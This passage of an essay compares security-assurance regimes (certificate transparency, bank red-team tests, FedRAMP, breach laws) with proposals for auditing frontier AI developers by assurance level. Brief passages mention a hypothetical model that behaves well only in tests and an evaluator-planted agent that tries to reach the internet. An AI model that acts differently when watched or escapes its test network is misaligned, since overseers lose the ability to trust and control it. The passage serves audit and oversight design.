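The logs have exposed unauthorized certificates from Symantec, a large issuer. But they don't prevent false certificates, and someone has to check them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina created 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits that it should have caught them earlier, since it operates logs and sells monitoring. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had left some alerts for its other names switched off because there were too many to review.

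Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign of misuse. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because Fina could have skipped the logs, since most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't require a receipt. Even where browsers require receipts, *SoK* (2023), a review of transparency systems, notes that monitors can't be sure of fetching every logged certificate.

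Log operators could also cheat by issuing a receipt for a certificate and never adding it to the log. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) models the system mathematically to test whether its evidence always identifies everyone responsible for a false certificate without implicating anyone innocent. The basic design passes this test only if the log is honest. No major browser checks for itself that a certificate is in the log, partly because asking the log would reveal which sites the user visits.

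Google's remedy is to collect a random selection of receipts from Chrome users who have opted in and check them against the logs. Treitz found that this kind of auditing removes the need to trust the log. It works best against large attacks. If Chrome sampled one connection in 10,000, an attack on 300,000 people like the one in Iran would produce about 30 reports, while an attack on five dissidents would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing any.

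### Removing an issuer

A browser maker can punish a certificate issuer without going to court. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would begin blocking certificates from Entrust that November. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced the same penalty for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, citing a pattern of compliance failures and broken promises to improve.

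Google's policy requires each issuer to provide value to Chrome's users that exceeds the risk of keeping it. The issuer therefore has to make the case for staying, and Google did not have to show that either company's failures had harmed anyone. Visa, by contrast, took Heartland off its list only after thieves had stolen the card numbers.

Removing an issuer from a browser's trusted list used to harm the websites that relied on its certificates. Comodo, which suffered a similar attack in 2011, had about a quarter of the market, and ENISA noted that some might consider an issuer that size too large to fail, because distrusting it would have broken a huge number of websites. The logs made a gentler penalty possible. When Chrome stops trusting an issuer, it can now reject certificates whose earliest receipt is later than a cutoff date and continue to accept older ones, which gives websites time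 to switch. Issuers know that browser makers are more likely to use a penalty that doesn't harm these websites.

Some cases are less serious than DigiNotar's. Chrome set a September 30 cutoff for one of Firmaprofesional's root certificates because seven certificates broke a new technical rule, according to a bug report hosted by Mozilla (2026). The company withdrew the root rather than seek an exemption. A strict enforcer will sometimes remove firms whose mistakes endangered nobody, and website owners have to accept its judgment.

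An AI version of the log would need something like the browser to refuse whatever isn't logged. A cloud company could refuse to host unregistered models, but that wouldn't stop a developer from running an unreleased model on its own computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead proposes compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its chips so that a large hidden training run would show up as missing computing power.

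Developers could copy part of the idea more easily. Before testing a model, a developer could publish a hash of its full list of planned tests, then reveal the list along with the results. Anyone could then check whether it had dropped a test with embarrassing results. But the developer could still run the tests privately beforehand and list only those the model passed, so an outside evaluator would have to choose some of the tests.

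### Attacks without warning

DigiNotar had an outside firm regularly try to break into its systems. In an ordinary penetration test, however, the company usually decides what the testers may attack, and its staff often know about the test in advance.

The Bank of England's CBEST scheme and the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework make such tests more realistic. Researchers first study who would likely attack a particular bank, and how. A separate team then imitates those attackers on the bank's live systems, and only a few people at the bank know about the exercise. Afterwards, the testers and the bank's defenders review what happened, and the bank plans repairs.

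Such a test measures how quickly staff detect an attack, which a list of controls can't. If the attackers reach the payment system on the ninth day and the staff first notice them on the twelfth, the bank learns that its detection is three days too slow, even if it has every required alarm.

But each exercise follows only a few routes, so a good result doesn't show that the others are secure. The reports stay confidential because they would help real thieves, so customers learn little from them. The cost limits the method mostly to institutions whose failure would hurt many other people.

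In a bug bounty program, a company pays strangers who report weaknesses. This attracts far more testers than any company could employ, but it still depends on staff who read the reports. Cloudflare received two reports about the false certificates through its program and misfiled both. It responded only after Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, posted the certificates on a public mailing list, within about half an hour of noticing the post.

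The leaders Gekker and colleagues interviewed ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective task in AI security, though the researchers who helped design the ranking exercise sell red-teaming. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends giving auditors secure test environments where the developer can't watch or influence the tests, and compares them to regulator-run sites for testing car emissions. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tried software for this with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that weren't in real use.

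A closer counterpart to TIBER-EU would test the developer's staff as well as the model. An evaluator could plant an agent inside the developer's test network, instruct it to try to reach the internet, and measure how long it takes anyone to notice. The evaluator wouldn't need to know whether the company's own models would try the same thing. After the incidents of 2026, this kind of test seems more urgent than another set of test questions.

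### Evidence that updates itself

If an employee switches off a safeguard on a random day and nobody notices until the next annual audit, it stays off for six months on average. With a quarterly check, the average is about six weeks, and with an automatic daily check it is half a day.

FedRAMP authorizes cloud services for US government agencies. Under its older process, vendors wrote long descriptions of their controls. FedRAMP 20x, which began in 2025, calls for evidence that software can collect and check automatically, such as a daily count of accounts that lack a second login step.

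A program can count those accounts, but it can't easily judge whether the right people have them. The vendor usually writes the query, and an administrator who leaves a group of accounts out of it can get a perfect score every day. Outsiders therefore need to check the query as well as the result.

AI products change even faster than cloud services. A developer can change a product's behavior without altering the underlying model by rewriting its standing instructions, relaxing a filter, giving it a new tool, or sending some users to a different model. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore bases the frequency of each check on how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happens, and automatically monitor the product's behavior. An audit's conclusion would lapse once one of its main assumptions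 stopped being true.

This improves on an annual certificate because the customer learns when to stop relying on it. But somebody has to write down those assumptions, and a developer would have reason to prefer vague ones. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are a step in the same direction.

### Consequences for silence and lies

DigiNotar detected false certificates on July 19, 2011, revoked the ones it found, and didn't promptly tell its customers or the government. The surge of certificate checks from Iran lasted from August 4 to August 29, so most of the recorded eavesdropping happened after the company knew about the break-in. ENISA concluded that prompt reporting would have considerably limited the damage. European law at the time required only telecommunications companies to report such breaches.

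Breach-notification laws penalize companies that don't disclose breaches. California's took effect in 2003, and every US state now has one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states that adopted these laws at different times and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. That effect is modest, and the laws are limited because companies have to report only the breaches they discover.

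Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In 2022, the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. The whistleblower, a former security executive at the company, received $2.61 million.

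That reward gives people an auditor rarely hears from, such as a security manager who knows that a control exists only on paper, a reason to speak up, and the company's directors know it. But the act protects only government money, and it punishes false statements rather than weak security, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to promise less. An AI developer could change "our safeguards prevent misuse" to "we have safeguards designed to reduce misuse" and cut its legal risk without improving any safeguards.

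California's SB 53 already requires large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. As with breaches, a developer can only report the incidents it notices.

### Four levels of AI audit

An audit can be accurate about everything it examined and still give the wrong impression of a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes several ways this happens. The auditor may study the best-known product while a riskier internal tool goes unchecked, or test a configuration that customers don't get. Parts that are safe on their own may be dangerous when combined. The public service may be well defended while the model's weights are poorly guarded, so a thief could take the weights and run the model without safeguards.

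The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how many such errors they exclude:

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the audit should catch | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
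| AAL-2, months | Some internal workings, training and testing logs, decision records; interviews with staff | Sloppiness; broken internal rules; selective reporting of good results | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, several years | All models, major decisions as they happen, detailed records of chip use | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
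| AAL-4, continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and physical inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. At AAL-2, she repeats some of the company's tests to see whether she gets the same results, and checks that the model she examined is the one customers use. This might let her conclude that the company followed its own release rules for a particular model. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

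An AAL number measures confidence in the audit's conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Readers can mistake a high level for strong protection, as they can with Common Criteria's levels, and developers would probably advertise "AAL-3" without saying what the auditor concluded.

An AAL-1 audit of a released product would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. An AAL-2 auditor might have asked about the test environment if it was in her sample. An AAL-3 audit covers all of the company's activities unless there is a reason to exclude them.

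In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-3 requires a trustworthy account of how a company has used its chips, continuous monitoring of its models, and a source of payment other than the company, none of which was ready. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy parties who assume the company will cheat, such as two governments checking an agreement. It would add chips that can prove what they have been running, inspectors who take some chips apart to look for tampering, and several audit teams independent of one another. The paper suggested that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

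Even a perfect AAL-4 audit would leave part of the problem unsolved, because the levels measure how hard it would be for a company to deceive its auditor. Birch, the hypothetical developer whose model behaves well only in tests, isn't deceiving anyone. The proposal acknowledges that an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available methods of training models to behave well. More access would at least let the auditor try steering.

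Two of the proposal's many authors work for AIUC, which sells certification and insurance. The proposal recommends that governments require frontier developers to have explicit insurance for AI risks when they sell to the state, which could bring AIUC business. Other authors come from organizations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research. These ties are a reason to be careful with recommendations that would enlarge the market for audits. They cast little doubt on the lists of what each level would miss, since sellers rarely volunteer the limits of what they sell.

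### Checking the auditors

To stop developers from picking lenient auditors, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The US Congress created that nonprofit after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The AI version could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. The proposal would also standardize the terms of engagement, so that developers couldn't shop around for easy ones, and make people wait before leaving an auditor to work for a developer, or the reverse.

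If an AI developer refuses to show an auditor something without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion. Financial auditors already work this way. Without such a rule, a developer could withhold information and still receive a clean report on the rest.

In September 2026, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator can watch decisions as they happen and may hear about problems that nobody would write down. She may also come to share her colleagues' assumptions after a year of working with them. How well the arrangement works depends largely on whether she can look into internal testing without asking first, who pays her, and whether she can publish a conclusion that the company dislikes.

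Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California lawmakers have considered a register of AI auditors. Customers could at least use a register to see who offers audits, but it can't keep auditors honest unless someone can remove them from it.

### Who should enforce the rules

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the American research organization RAND, studied seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They identified four elements that a working regime needs:

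- An organization with the authority, money and expertise to run it
- Clear security requirements
- A way to verify compliance
- Penalties, or benefits that it can take away

Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps. Mitch and colleagues then rated four options for AI, considering how to protect AI companies from theft and sabotage rather than whether their models behave well:

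| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Keeps burden on industry low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for sale to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification that the industry runs | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation, with government help | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, since none of the options existed to be measured. The researchers expect little of industry-run certification because it would be voluntary, like the White House accord, and its founders would have to keep the standards easy enough to attract members. But companies might more willingly follow rules they had helped write, and they know which rules would work in practice.

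The browser makers are private companies, yet they run a regime with all four elements, including a penalty that issuers fear. Industry enforcement worked here because one part of the industry had power over another and a reason to protect its own users. Issuers can't reach most users without the browser makers, and the browser makers don't sell the certificates they judge in these cases.

It is hard to find a company in that position in AI. The large cloud companies could refuse to host a careless developer's models, but several of them have invested in developers or build competing models. The US government could more plausibly enforce rules as a buyer, which is RAND's second option, but the rules would not apply to a developer that declined to sell to it.

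### What checking costs

*Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. These amounts are small for a developer with billions in revenue, but a startup with $5 million in revenue would spend 6 to 12 percent of it on the cheapest audit. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could keep small firms out of the market, and they recommend matching the requirements to each firm's risk and resources. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would exempt most startups, but not a small company that trained such a model.

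Secrecy is a harder problem. Letting auditors access a model's weights gives spies more people to steal them from, and an auditor who works for two rivals could carry ideas between them. Companies considering a merger already protect their secrets by letting a small team that takes no part in business decisions read the documents in a closed environment. Similar arrangements could work for audits, but they are slow and make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's conclusions.

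Qualified auditors are also scarce. An auditor needs to understand AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, and people who understand all three can often earn more at the companies they would audit. If a law required audits before enough good auditors existed, developers would hire whoever was available. The proposal suggests combining specialists from several organizations under one lead auditor. That would help, but the same few specialists would probably be on every team.

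The table compares the reforms by the gap each one narrows and what a company would have to do to fake the result.

| Reform | Gap it narrows | What faking it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Public logs | Issuers' mistakes stay hidden | Help from at least two logs, and the risk of removal from browsers |
| Realistic attack tests | Auditors confirm that a control exists but not that it works | Corrupting the testers, or secretly warning the defenders |
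| Continuous evidence | Security slips after the audit | Falsifying the data every day instead of once a year |
| Breach-notification laws | Customers don't hear about breaches | Keeping every employee who knows quiet |
| False Claims Act | Promises on paper cost nothing | Risking triple damages and a whistleblower with a reward to earn |
| AAL-2 audits and above | The audit covers only the best-behaved system | Keeping logs, records and staff interviews consistent with a false story |
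| Auditor of auditors | Companies choose lenient assessors | Finding an auditor willing to risk its accreditation |
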